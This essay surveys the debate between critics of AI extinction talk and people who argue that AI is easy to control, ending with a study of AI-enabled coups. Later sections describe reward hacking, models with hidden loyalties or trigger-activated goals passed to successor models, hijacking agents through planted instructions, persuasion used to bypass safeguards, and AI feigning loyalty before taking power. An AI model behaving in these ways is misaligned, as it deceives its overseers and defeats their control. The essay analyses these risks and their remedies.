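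The little evidence that is easy to count offers little support for the charge of distraction. In the autumn of 2023, US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed forums to teach senators about AI. One concerned doomsday scenarios, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. But the guests at the opening forum included the heads of most of the big technology companies and fewer labor and civil rights leaders. As at Bletchley Park, the critics have a stronger complaint about who spoke than about the topics.

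### The TESCREAL paper

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a deeper accusation, which no survey could test. They started using the word TESCREAL in 2023, and in April 2024 they published a paper on it in a special issue of the journal First Monday titled "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power." They wanted to explain why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence.

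The letters stand for seven overlapping movements:

- Transhumanism, which favors using technology to enhance human beings
- Extropianism, an optimistic branch of transhumanism that looks forward to "posthuman" minds and life in space
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that people will soon create an intelligence greater than their own
- Cosmism, which is close to extropianism
- Rationalism, here meaning a community around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to reason better
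- Effective altruism, which uses evidence to find the best ways of doing good
- Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter enormously in ethics

Gebru and Torres trace all seven movements back through transhumanism to the eugenicists of the early twentieth century. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they think the movements share members, a preoccupation with utopia and apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, including an obsession with IQ, and extensive funding from billionaires. On this account, those who promise utopia and those who warn of apocalypse belong to the same tradition, and both treat AGI as the most important thing in the world.

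Gebru and Torres connect this history to corporate power. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page introducing their paper, blames the pursuit of AGI for systems that "harm marginalized groups and centralize power," and says AGI's promoters use the language of safety to escape accountability. A company can call itself a safety organization because it worries about a future machine, then use that reputation to deflect questions about the product it sells today. Gebru and Torres think talk of safety helps to build the harmful systems, which is a different charge from the claim that it uses up limited public attention.

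The main objection is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. *Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post, makes this objection bluntly, accusing Torres of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by where it came from. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics," also developed the idea of correlation, and Ronald Fisher, another committed eugenicist, did much to establish the significance tests that Hoes and Gilardi used. That is no reason to reject Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. A warning about runaway AI could likewise come from a tradition with ugly roots and still be correct.

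Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that the bundle isn't one ideology. The acronym covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and Marc Andreessen, who thinks delaying it causes deaths. An effective altruist can donate to malaria charities and fear advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan writes for Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, but concedes that the word is useful for pointing out assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual. Whatever their philosophy, people who think AI could kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change.

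That seems right about extinction risk, but the history can still matter for other questions. If the people who decide what AI should do for humanity have contempt for some of humanity, that is a reason not to leave the decision to them. Beliefs that spread within a rich and close-knit group also deserve extra checking, since members may hold them partly because their friends and employers do, but checking them still means looking at the evidence about AI.

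The paper also makes an engineering argument that doesn't depend on its historical claims. Gebru and Torres say nobody can test a system that is supposed to do everything, because there is no definite list of what it should and should not be used for. An engineer can test whether a bridge carries a given load, but there is no comparable test for whether a system is "beneficial for all of humanity." They therefore consider such systems inherently unsafe and want developers to build ones with a defined purpose. This suggests that they don't expect developers to get AI to do what they intend easily, which counts against the idea that Gebru, at least, fears the companies because she expects their systems to work as intended.

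### A distraction can be real

Suppose a hospital's managers answer every question about dirty wards by talking about the next pandemic. They are changing the subject, and patients get infections because of it. Proof that the managers had cynical motives would be a good reason to inspect the wards, but it wouldn't be evidence about whether a pandemic will come.

The distraction charge has the same limit. In the version that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct from newspapers and blogs, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. The conclusion is that, by having these effects, such talk distracts from the harms AI does today. No step is about whether a capable AI system could escape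 control, so the argument could be sound even if one were about to.

Swoboda and colleagues think the distraction argument is unsound. They point out that ChatGPT explains the rush of investment better than any letter, and that executives in other industries dominated policy without predicting the end of the world. They accept that there may be some trade-offs, for instance between removing prejudice from training data and doing research aimed at future systems. Their case is weaker than it looks because it relies on Grunewald's figures and a few examples, such as California. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

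In practice, the charge of distraction often depends on how large the critic thinks the danger is. People call something a distraction when they think it deserves less attention than it gets, and anyone who thought AI had a one in ten chance of killing everybody could hardly say that about a two-day summit. So critics who make the charge usually assume that the risk is small, and they need a separate argument to show that it is.

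Price argues that such an argument must meet a very high bar, because the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing seven people, NASA's managers put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Price suggests, as a crude minimum, that a technology that might threaten everyone should be as safe as commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. The editors of Nature had nothing like the evidence to be that confident, and Price calls their dismissal "little short of reckless."

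The obvious objection to Price's principle is that anybody could demand attention by imagining a big enough catastrophe. Price answers that the probabilities leading researchers give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Critics who think those researchers are guessing, or have money at stake, will not find that decisive. The principle is also more useful for deciding when to take a danger seriously than for deciding how to divide a budget. A permanent seizure of power by a few people would be a catastrophe too, so by the same reasoning the critics' warnings about companies and governments deserve attention even from someone who thinks such an outcome unlikely.

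Price wants people to work on both kinds of danger together, and many of the organizations that wrote to Sunak could agree. They called the existential risks "remote," but they asked for a place at the summit and for action on AI that already decides who gets hired. A trade union can make both demands without an opinion on whether AI will do what its developers intend. Critics who said only that the summit distracted from present harms took no position on how hard alignment is.

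Gebru, Bender and their co-authors went beyond the charge of distraction. They also called the powerful digital minds "imagined," a claim about the technology that evidence about headlines, grants or bills could not support.

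## 2023 to 2025: why these critics reject misalignment risk

Anyone who calls runaway AI imaginary needs a reason, and a belief that AI will obey its controllers is only one of those available.

The critics' published reasons fall into five groups:

- AI systems are too weak to escape anyone's control.
- "General intelligence" is a story that helps companies sell products and attract investors.
- Software has no aims of its own, so it makes no sense to call it misaligned.
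- Before asking whether AI is aligned, people should ask with whom.
- Ordinary engineering and institutions can keep AI under control.

Many critics use more than one of these, sometimes in the same breath.

### Too weak to take over

The fullest case that AI is weak comes from Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con*, a 2025 book finished in late 2024. Publishers Weekly's review quotes their claim that "the AI project has always been more fantasy than reality." The book's first chapter begins at one of Senator Schumer's forums in late 2023, where he asked everyone for their "p(doom)," the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna think such numbers have no data behind them and let powerful people imagine themselves as heroes while ignoring people the technology already hurts. One of their examples is Porcha Woodruff. Detroit police arrested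 her in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, because face recognition software had matched her photograph to footage of someone stealing a car. She began having contractions in custody.

Besides repeating the distraction charge, they argue that "AI" is a marketing term for at least five kinds of automation: making decisions about people, classifying things, recommending products or posts, converting one format into another (such as speech into text), and generating text and images. Using one name for all of them makes each look cleverer than it is. Someone who has had a pleasant conversation with a chatbot may be more willing to trust software that helps set bail, though the two have little in common. Chatbots have the strongest effect because people instinctively imagine a mind behind fluent language, as Bender had argued in *Stochastic Parrots*.

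In June 2026, Hanna repeated the point to an audience in Toronto. According to *A Discussion with Alex Hanna, Author of the AI CON* (2026), she said the label makes people think a system that produces believable text is also good at other things, such as math.

By the end of the year AI could do a great deal of math. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach but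 said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026).

Progress on ordinary paid work has also been fast. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) measured how often AI agents completed real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent did so on 2.5 percent of them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 percent for the company's newest model.

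The claim that these systems are too weak to worry about is therefore wrong as a general description. Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step, so a proof can't pass just by sounding plausible. *“The AI Con” Con*, a hostile review of the book, says its picture of AI's abilities would have suited the systems of 2020. That criticism is harsh, but the gap between the book's picture and what AI can do has widened since.

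Some of the book's arguments still hold. Mathematics is unusually easy to check, whereas no program can certify a lawyer's brief. The model that scored 41.3 percent also fell short on more than half of the freelance projects. Hanna told Hendrix (2025), in *Taking on the AI Con*, that AI makes jobs worse partly because workers end up babysitting chatbots, and an agent with that record needs that kind of supervision. The advice to judge each tool separately is also good, since a tool that can prove a theorem about prime numbers does nothing to help the next woman whose photograph resembles a thief's.

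Bender and Hanna see AI as weak, but they don't assume it obeys its controllers. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a May episode of their podcast (Bender and Hanna, 2026), Bender described AI agents as text generators that people have connected to other software "so that you can have random actions taken in the world." She thus rejects both the premise that AI becomes very capable and the premise that it does what its controllers intend.

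Critics who rejected misalignment risk because AI systems were weak now need a different reason. The failure of their original reason doesn't prove that the risk is high, because a system can excel at mathematics and never resist its operators.

### A story that serves its sellers

*The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of the AI Now Institute's 2025 report *Artificial Power*, focuses on the term artificial general intelligence (AGI). It traces the term to 1997, when it was used to distinguish AGI from expert systems, programs that followed rules and worked only in narrow fields. Companies such as OpenAI revived the term in the 2010s, and its meaning has been flexible ever since. Microsoft and OpenAI's agreement reportedly defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits, so an advertising system that made enough money would qualify.

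AI Now argues that AGI is so vague and grand a goal that it can justify almost anything. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has played down the climate impact of data centers, arguing that people are not organized to solve climate change anyway, so AGI offers the best chance. Unlike earlier sellers of technical fixes, promoters of AGI do not have to explain how their fix would work. AI Now thinks extinction warnings have much the same effect as promises about AGI, because they make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage a race with China.

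In *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, his account of a talk by Bender, Horgan (2026) compares AI executives to mobsters who offer protection from a threat they create. The comparison works against the critics, because a protection racket relies on a real threat that the mobsters will burn down the shop if the owner doesn't pay. If the danger from AI is imaginary, the executives are running some other kind of fraud.

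The motives may not be so cynical either. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* mentions that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used to lead chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office, which sounds more like faith than salesmanship.

A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. A drug company profits from saying that its vaccine works, but a trial can show whether it does. AI Now did offer some evidence about the technology. It cited a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of AI, in which 76 percent of nearly 500 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It also dismissed FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, arguing that it tests only a narrow ability to answer closed-ended questions.

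Both points were reasonable in mid-2025, but the survey is now old, and the Riemann hypothesis was an open problem, not an exam question with an answer key. AI Now can fairly reply that it is still mathematics, and that the companies had promised to cure cancer and fix the climate. It can also point to the 1980s, when the Reagan administration, worried about Japan, spent $1 billion on a Strategic Computing Initiative that had ambitions close to AGI and did not meet its own goals. Governments have believed this story before when it was false, so it is reasonable to ask for better evidence than a press release, which a computer-checked proof provides.

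Most of AI Now's chapter has no bearing on whether AI would obey. The exception is a passing remark that power would be further concentrated in a handful of companies "if AGI ever were achieved." This assumes that the companies would stay in charge of AGI, which is the easy-alignment argument. Little can be concluded from the remark, though, because the chapter's purpose is to persuade readers that nobody should plan around AGI.

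### Machines without aims

A different objection, which would apply even to very capable systems, is that the focus should be on the people behind AI. Bender told National Geographic that she doesn't worry about algorithms bursting into consciousness and deciding to kill everyone, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). On the podcast in May, her guest Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University, said "The problem here is people" and compared AI with nuclear weapons. She pointed out that people have argued about the bomb for 80 years without suggesting that it has intentions, and that they discuss the governments that build it and might use it. Maréchal thinks talk of superintelligence shifts the blame from the people who build, sell and deploy AI to a made-up being.

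Misalignment requires only goal-directed behavior, which means that a system keeps steering toward some result when circumstances change. A chess program has no wish to win, but if its opponent blocks one attack, it finds another and still wins. Even if software cannot want anything, calling it misaligned looks like a category error only if we assume that misalignment requires wanting, consciousness, or malice.

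We don't need a theory of what a system feels to explain why it steers toward the wrong result. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a well-known example. Developers trained a program to race a boat in a video game and rewarded it for points. The program learned to circle in one spot, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. It did this because its training favored points, while its developers wanted it to win. Narayanan and Kapoor are doubtful about the danger of misalignment, but not because they are confused about minds.

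The physicist Max Tegmark had suggested at a Senate event that humans keep other animals in zoos because humans are smarter, and that smarter machines might do the same to us. Bender replied that plenty of viruses and bacteria "can take us out." Her point was that intelligence doesn't decide who dominates whom, and she is right. But her example is also a good counterexample to the idea that only something with agency can escape human control. A virus has no aims in any interesting sense, and people still lose control of it. Maréchal's comparison to a bomb doesn't help much either if one substitutes a power station, because the Chernobyl reactor had no agency and its operators still could not stop it in 1986.

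The moral half of the argument is stronger. Hanna complained that David Krueger, another speaker at the Senate event, displaced accountability by focusing on how autonomous AI might become rather than on who connects it to critical systems. A company would find it convenient to blame its machine, but a company whose factory leaks poison gas is responsible because it lost control of the gas. One can hold people accountable for what they connect an AI agent to and also worry about what the agent will do.

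In a talk, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) says that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and then mistakenly dismiss existential risk altogether. He thinks the basic danger is the power such systems would give to whoever uses them, including people who want to make new weapons. If so, AI could still kill everyone even if these critics are right that machines have no aims.

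### Tools and agents in a survey of researchers

Many people who build AI see it as merely a tool. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and got 111 replies. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 16 percent worked in industry. Another 9 percent, about ten people, were AI safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship with which Field was also affiliated.

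| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 43% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |

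Field found that people who expected AI to remain a tool without goals also tended to think that they could switch it off and that others exaggerated the risk. Field called this the "controllable tool" view and the opposing one the "uncontrollable agent" view. The two camps are loose, because Field linked any beliefs with a correlation of at least 0.25, which is modest. The response rate was 10 percent, so the percentages are also a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

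The least worried respondents knew the least about alignment research. Across the whole sample, 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence," the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that better explanations would help, which may be true. But the least worried respondents could know little about the research because they aren't worried, since people seldom read about a subject they think is silly. The safety researchers knew slightly less about standard machine learning.

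In Field's survey, respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool generally wanted AGI sooner, while those who said that nobody should ever build it mostly denied that people could always turn it off. Bender and Hanna don't fit either group. They share the first group's view that AI has no goals, but they reject that group's plans for AGI. Field didn't ask about corporate power, so the survey can't show how common this combination of views is. It does show that people who call AI a tool can mean either that it has no mind or that it will do as it's told.

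### A critic who worries about losing control

Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, is as much a part of the fairness and accountability tradition as anyone. In February 2025, a year and a half before AI agents attacked a company, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should stop short of full autonomy. All four worked at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download.

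They rank systems by how much people leave to the model:

| Kind of system | What the model does | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that doesn't affect the program's next step | Everything |
| Router | Chooses which path the program takes | How each step works |
| Tool call | Chooses how to use a tool | Which steps the program takes |
| Multi-step agent | Chooses which steps to take, when and how, and whether to continue | Which tools exist |
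| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that risk grows as people give up control. An agent that gets a fact wrong may choose the wrong tool and build each later step on the mistake, whereas a chatbot would only produce a wrong sentence. An outsider can also hijack an agent, for example by instructing it to send out confidential files, and then use the files to find more victims. At the highest level of autonomy, they write, freedom to create and run code "enables the potential to override human control." They would accept agents that leave people some control.

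Mitchell and colleagues reach this position while doubting that AI has real agency. Philosophers usually explain an agent's actions by its beliefs and desires, and AI systems are not known to have either. Mitchell shares Bender's view of what these machines are but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about whether people can lose control of them. She fears that this could happen through errors in a system with unlimited access, even if the system has no ambitions. She and her colleagues are concerned with deaths, privacy and security, on the scale that safety engineers usually deal with, rather than with extinction.

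The proposal defines full autonomy inconsistently. In the table, any model that writes and runs new code counts as fully autonomous, but elsewhere in the paper the code must also go "beyond predefined constraints." Coding agents are now widely used, and many of them run in restricted environments, so they meet the first definition but not the second. A ban based on the first definition would outlaw many of the tools the software industry now uses, while the scope of a ban based on the second would depend on how well the constraints hold. Either ban assumes that AI does not reliably do what its developers intend.

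### Aligned with whom?

Another objection is that the technical agenda for AI safety is inadequate. Its best-known statement is *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson 2023), published in Science in July 2023 by Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. They pointed out that AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research on advanced AI while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from the systems people already used. They called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as studying an AI system's risks within the social systems it is part of.

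For example, software that suggests drug doses might pass every laboratory test while making one mistake in a thousand. A hospital buys it and, to recover the cost, lays off the pharmacists who checked prescriptions. The software is just as accurate, but its mistakes now reach patients. Engineers who examined only the model would not find the cause.

However, the question of whose terms AI should serve is not a good reason to dismiss misalignment risk. People have every right to ask who sets an advanced AI system's goals, but they also need the system to pursue those goals, whoever sets them. If the system pursued different goals, a democratic assembly that had set them would be no better off than a billionaire.

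Lazar and Nelson wanted to limit the "current and potential dangers of advanced AI," which could include loss of control. Others have built on this. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges past conflict over priorities but finds significant overlap in what the different groups want. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field properly includes bias, misinformation and privacy, and that people should judge each effort to prevent harm on its merits.

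The question of who gives an AI system its orders becomes more urgent if alignment succeeds, because it hardly matters whom a system was supposed to obey if it obeys nobody. But people can ask that question without predicting that the system will obey.

### Ordinary engineering can control it

Narayanan and Kapoor are close to the critics' tradition but not central to it. They have documented the failures of software that predicts who will commit a crime or mistreat a child, but they also think AI could eventually matter as much as electricity. They call AI "normal technology", meaning that people can and should stay in control of it, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

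Narayanan and Kapoor start by separating capability from power. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they argue that a capable system can't do catastrophic damage unless it also has power, such as control of money, machinery or weapons. Many alignment researchers assume that very capable AI will get this power, so they try to make sure it behaves well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from getting the power.

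These critics think the way organizations adopt technology already reduces misalignment risk. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ran red lights and stole them, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone let such a system run a factory. Hospitals and airlines adopt technology even more slowly, with reason. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals, because it relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

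For systems that do get through, Narayanan and Kapoor list methods from other kinds of engineering. Auditors can test a system before and during its use. Circuit breakers can halt it when something passes a limit, as they do on stock exchanges. Under "least privilege," each program gets only the access it needs, so an agent that books meetings can't move money. Alignment researchers consider a system that behaves well in tests and badly later one of the hardest cases. Narayanan and Kapoor call even this "a mere engineering problem," arguing that developers can use AI to detect deception and can look inside the system they are testing.

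They are optimistic about controlling AI from outside but have much less faith in aligning the model itself, at least as a defense against misuse. A model asked for a persuasive email can't detect whether the customer is selling shoes or stealing passwords. An email filter at the recipient's end has a better chance.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most "speculative" of the risks they discuss, meaning that further research could show the risk to be zero. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, objects to creating a category of speculative risks and then giving it low priority. The asteroid example tends to support this objection,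 because astronomers responded to the speculative risk by pointing more telescopes at the asteroid.

The reply also disputes that control without alignment is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They admitted that control would be much easier if they were right, since a persuasive AI could talk people into bypassing its safeguards. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This makes the prediction look less likely but doesn't quite refute it, because people often give to charity gladly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had noted in advance.

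In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organizations to adopt AI. Their answer is resilience, which means strengthening potential targets, for instance by helping schools, hospitals and power grid operators find their security holes. They expect many of the same defenses to work against misaligned AI. They also admit that the US government has done little of this so far, which means much of their argument depends on work that hasn't been done.

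Of the five reasons, only this one resembles a belief that alignment is easy. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can control AI, then consider what people will do with it. They say that if AI is normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and concentration of power matter far more than catastrophe, because these harms come from people and organizations pursuing their own interests. For the same reason, they oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies. If one company's AI agent ran almost every consumer device, they would worry more about the company's power than about an accident.

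These critics' position only partly resembles the easy-alignment argument. They don't expect AI to make human workers superfluous, which that argument depends on, and they leave out military AI, where its implications are most frightening. They also rely on auditors, regulators and access restrictions, rather than the AI itself, to ensure obedience. A dictator who wanted to replace an army with AI would have to recreate those controls and would need people to run them.

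The lesser-known *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) comes closer. It follows Whittaker in treating extinction talk as a distraction from the concentration of computing power, and adds that standard techniques have cut rates of catastrophic failure "by orders of magnitude year after year." El Louadi, a management scholar in Tunis, gives no figures for this, but does make the two arguments together, which Bender, Hanna and AI Now did not.

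## 2023 to 2025: the easy-alignment argument compared with the critics' own

Most people who argue directly that controllable AI could help humans misuse power come from outside the fairness and accountability tradition. Several work on AI safety, and they write more about coups than about staffing apps.

### Why AI might be easy to control

The machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the best-known technical case for easy alignment in their late 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent, a figure that Byrnes (2023) soon disputed in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. In September 2023, Pope had won a $50,000 first prize from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of alignment research, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. His winning essay argued against the idea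 of a "sharp left turn," in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable and stops sharing human values.

Belrose and Pope compare controlling AI with controlling people. A general can pay soldiers, train them and threaten them, but can't see what they are thinking or adjust their brains. AI developers can read every number inside a model, and training directly changes those numbers in small steps toward the behavior the developers reward. Developers also decide everything the model sees. They can put it in thousands of invented situations, erase its memory and try again, so it can't adapt to the tests.

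Research on controlling AI also returns a lot for the money. Pope pointed out that nobody would spend $50 million on a procedure that made one person perfectly obedient, but a company would spend that much on a model it can copy as often as it likes. Belrose and Pope expect each generation of controllable AI to help control the next, and think this could continue even as AI becomes very capable.

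Belrose and Pope argue that jailbreaks, in which users talk chatbots into breaking their developers' rules, are not evidence that AI is hard to control. They see a jailbreak as a way of controlling AI, since the model still does what a human wants, even if that human is the user rather than the developer. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, answered in a comment on Byrnes's post that if a developer wants a model never to produce racist text, and a little prodding gets it to, the developer has failed to align it. Marks's point is the relevant one for the political argument, because a general who seizes power with robot soldiers needs them to obey the general. If they obey whoever talked to them last, the coup could quickly fail.

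Marks was more worried about what training rewards. Suppose people rate a model's answers by pressing a thumbs-up button. The model might learn the goal of satisfying people or the goal of getting the button pressed. As long as satisfied people always press the button, the developers can't tell which goal it has learned. A very capable model might later find ways to get the button pressed without satisfying anyone.

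Other replies questioned how much the developers' advantages help. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objects that having all of a model's numbers is far from understanding them. Byrnes expects future AI to keep learning after it leaves the laboratory, so developers would learn less and less from tests of the original version. Belrose replied that developers could let the AI learn during the tests too. Byrnes also thinks an easy solution would not be enough, because somebody will still build an AI that ruthlessly pursues a goal, perhaps to make money or just to see what happens.

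Belrose and Pope have good reason to say that developers have more ways to control a model than anyone has to control a person. But this is weak support for putting the risk of extinction at only 1 percent, since people are hard to control, and an AI system could be easier to control than a person and still be dangerous. It is much stronger support for a fear of dictators, because a ruler who replaces soldiers with machines needs only machines that are less likely to refuse orders than the soldiers were.

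### From obedient AI to powerful people

Pope drew the political conclusion in another 2023 essay. Intelligence is now spread fairly evenly, in the sense that a billionaire's brain is not a million times better than anyone else's. A billionaire who wants a thousand clever assistants has to find a thousand people, and any of them may quit or talk to a reporter. Pope expects AI to let governments, companies and rich individuals turn money directly into loyal intelligence, and thinks a society that becomes centralized enough may never recover.

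Some of this would not need very advanced AI. Pope thought GPT-4 was already good enough to read a whole population's messages and pick out dissidents, and that the main obstacle was collecting the messages. This is close to Whittaker's argument about surveillance, though Pope started from the opposite position.

Pope also thought that cost works against centralization. Running a model costs far less than training it, so many people can afford to use a skill once an AI system has learned it. For this reason, Pope considered permanent restrictions on who may use the best AI to be among the most dangerous rules. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the AI education group fast.ai, similarly warns that if only a few organizations may build powerful models, those organizations and anyone unscrupulous enough to steal from them could become more powerful than any state.

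Belrose and Pope believe that alignment is easy, but other writers only assume it. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats alignment with an AI system's operators as "more or less solved," and acknowledges that this is a big assumption. Its main concern is that machines will replace labor, which nearly everyone can sell. Power would then move to whoever owns the machines, and a few people already own much of the world's capital.

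*All Watched Over* (2026) makes neither assumption. It starts from the trend that better AI has required ever larger data centers, which few can afford. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has compared future AI to a country of geniuses in a data center, and the essay discusses whether the AI or the company that owns the data center would rule that country. It treats concentration of power in either one as a possible "default path." The economics are the same in both cases, and whether the company or the AI ends up in charge depends on how difficult alignment is.

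### How an AI-enabled coup would work

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed account of how someone might use AI to seize a country. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, planning and hacking, and describes three dangers.

The first is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. It can be built without anyone plotting anything. Suppose an army buys robots to replace soldiers as tension with a rival power rises. Its contractors train them to follow both the law and the head of state, and in the rush nobody settles which comes first. Years later the head of state gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out.

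If the head of an AI company had replaced most of its researchers with obedient AI, he could also tell that AI to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would build the same loyalty into its successor, and each successor would do the same until one was running the army's drones. The army would test the drones, but if the company were far ahead of everyone else, the army might have no experts able to find the hidden loyalty. Researchers have already built small models that hide a goal until a particular signal appears, so the idea isn't pure speculation.

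The last danger is that a few people keep the best AI for themselves. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert, each doing at least a month's thinking in a day. An executive with sole access could have them look for legal loopholes, design weapons or hack into military robots built by others. An executive planning a coup wouldn't need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest stayed in barracks.

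This resembles the easy-alignment argument, but Forethought says in a footnote that aligning AI "might prove easy or difficult," and its argument covers both. A plotter only needs AI that seems trustworthy, even if it isn't. If AI only pretends to be loyal, a coup might succeed for a while, until the AI takes power from the new ruler. If AI is obviously disloyal, fewer people will attempt one.

In *AI-enabled coups*, the post that announced their report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call such coups comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected, and note that many of the same measures help against both. An auditor who searches a model for hidden loyalty to an executive might also find that the model has hidden goals of its own.

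In the comments on the post, readers argued about whether preventing one kind of takeover could make the other more likely. One argued that a human takeover might be the best thing that could happen to humanity if it were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and prevented one by ending the race to build AI. The reply was that a coup is also an ideal opportunity for misaligned AI, so if the AI hands power back to the plotter, alignment was probably going well and the coup had little AI takeover risk left to prevent. That reply is convincing for a race within one country, though a coup in the United States wouldn't stop a race with China.

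Many of Forethought's remedies involve training AI to refuse. For example, Forethought says military AI should follow the law and refuse illegal orders, even from the top. This remedy depends on alignment, perhaps more than the coup does, because a model that ignores its training may also ignore the rule against coups. It is also unclear who should interpret the law in doubtful cases. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those people gain enormous power. A committee that interprets the rules could stage a coup, and an AI that relies on its own reading might act on a loophole nobody foresaw.

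Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend testing AI on huge numbers of such cases in advance. They also suggest cruder protections that depend less on the AI's judgment, such as buying weapons from several suppliers, requiring several people to approve an order, and fitting robots with an off switch that the AI can't override.

### The two arguments side by side

The critics and the people who worry about coups both fear concentrated power, but they agree on little else:

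| | Argument from obedient AI | Critics' argument |
|---|---|---|
| Capability assumed | Better than top human experts, and able to replace soldiers and officials | Useful enough to deploy, or to serve as an excuse |
| Role of alignment | AI obeys the people who seize power, or seems to | None |
| Who gains power | A head of state, a general or the head of an AI company | Big technology companies, employers, police and immigration agencies |
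| How | By replacing people who could refuse, hiding loyalties in AI or keeping the best AI for themselves | By owning data centers, winning contracts, watching people and weakening workers' bargaining position |
| When | Once AI surpasses the experts, which many researchers in 2025 thought plausible within 5 to 10 years | Already |
| Remedy | Audits for hidden loyalties, AI that refuses illegal orders, several suppliers, shared access | Antitrust, privacy and labor law, unions, local refusal of data centers |

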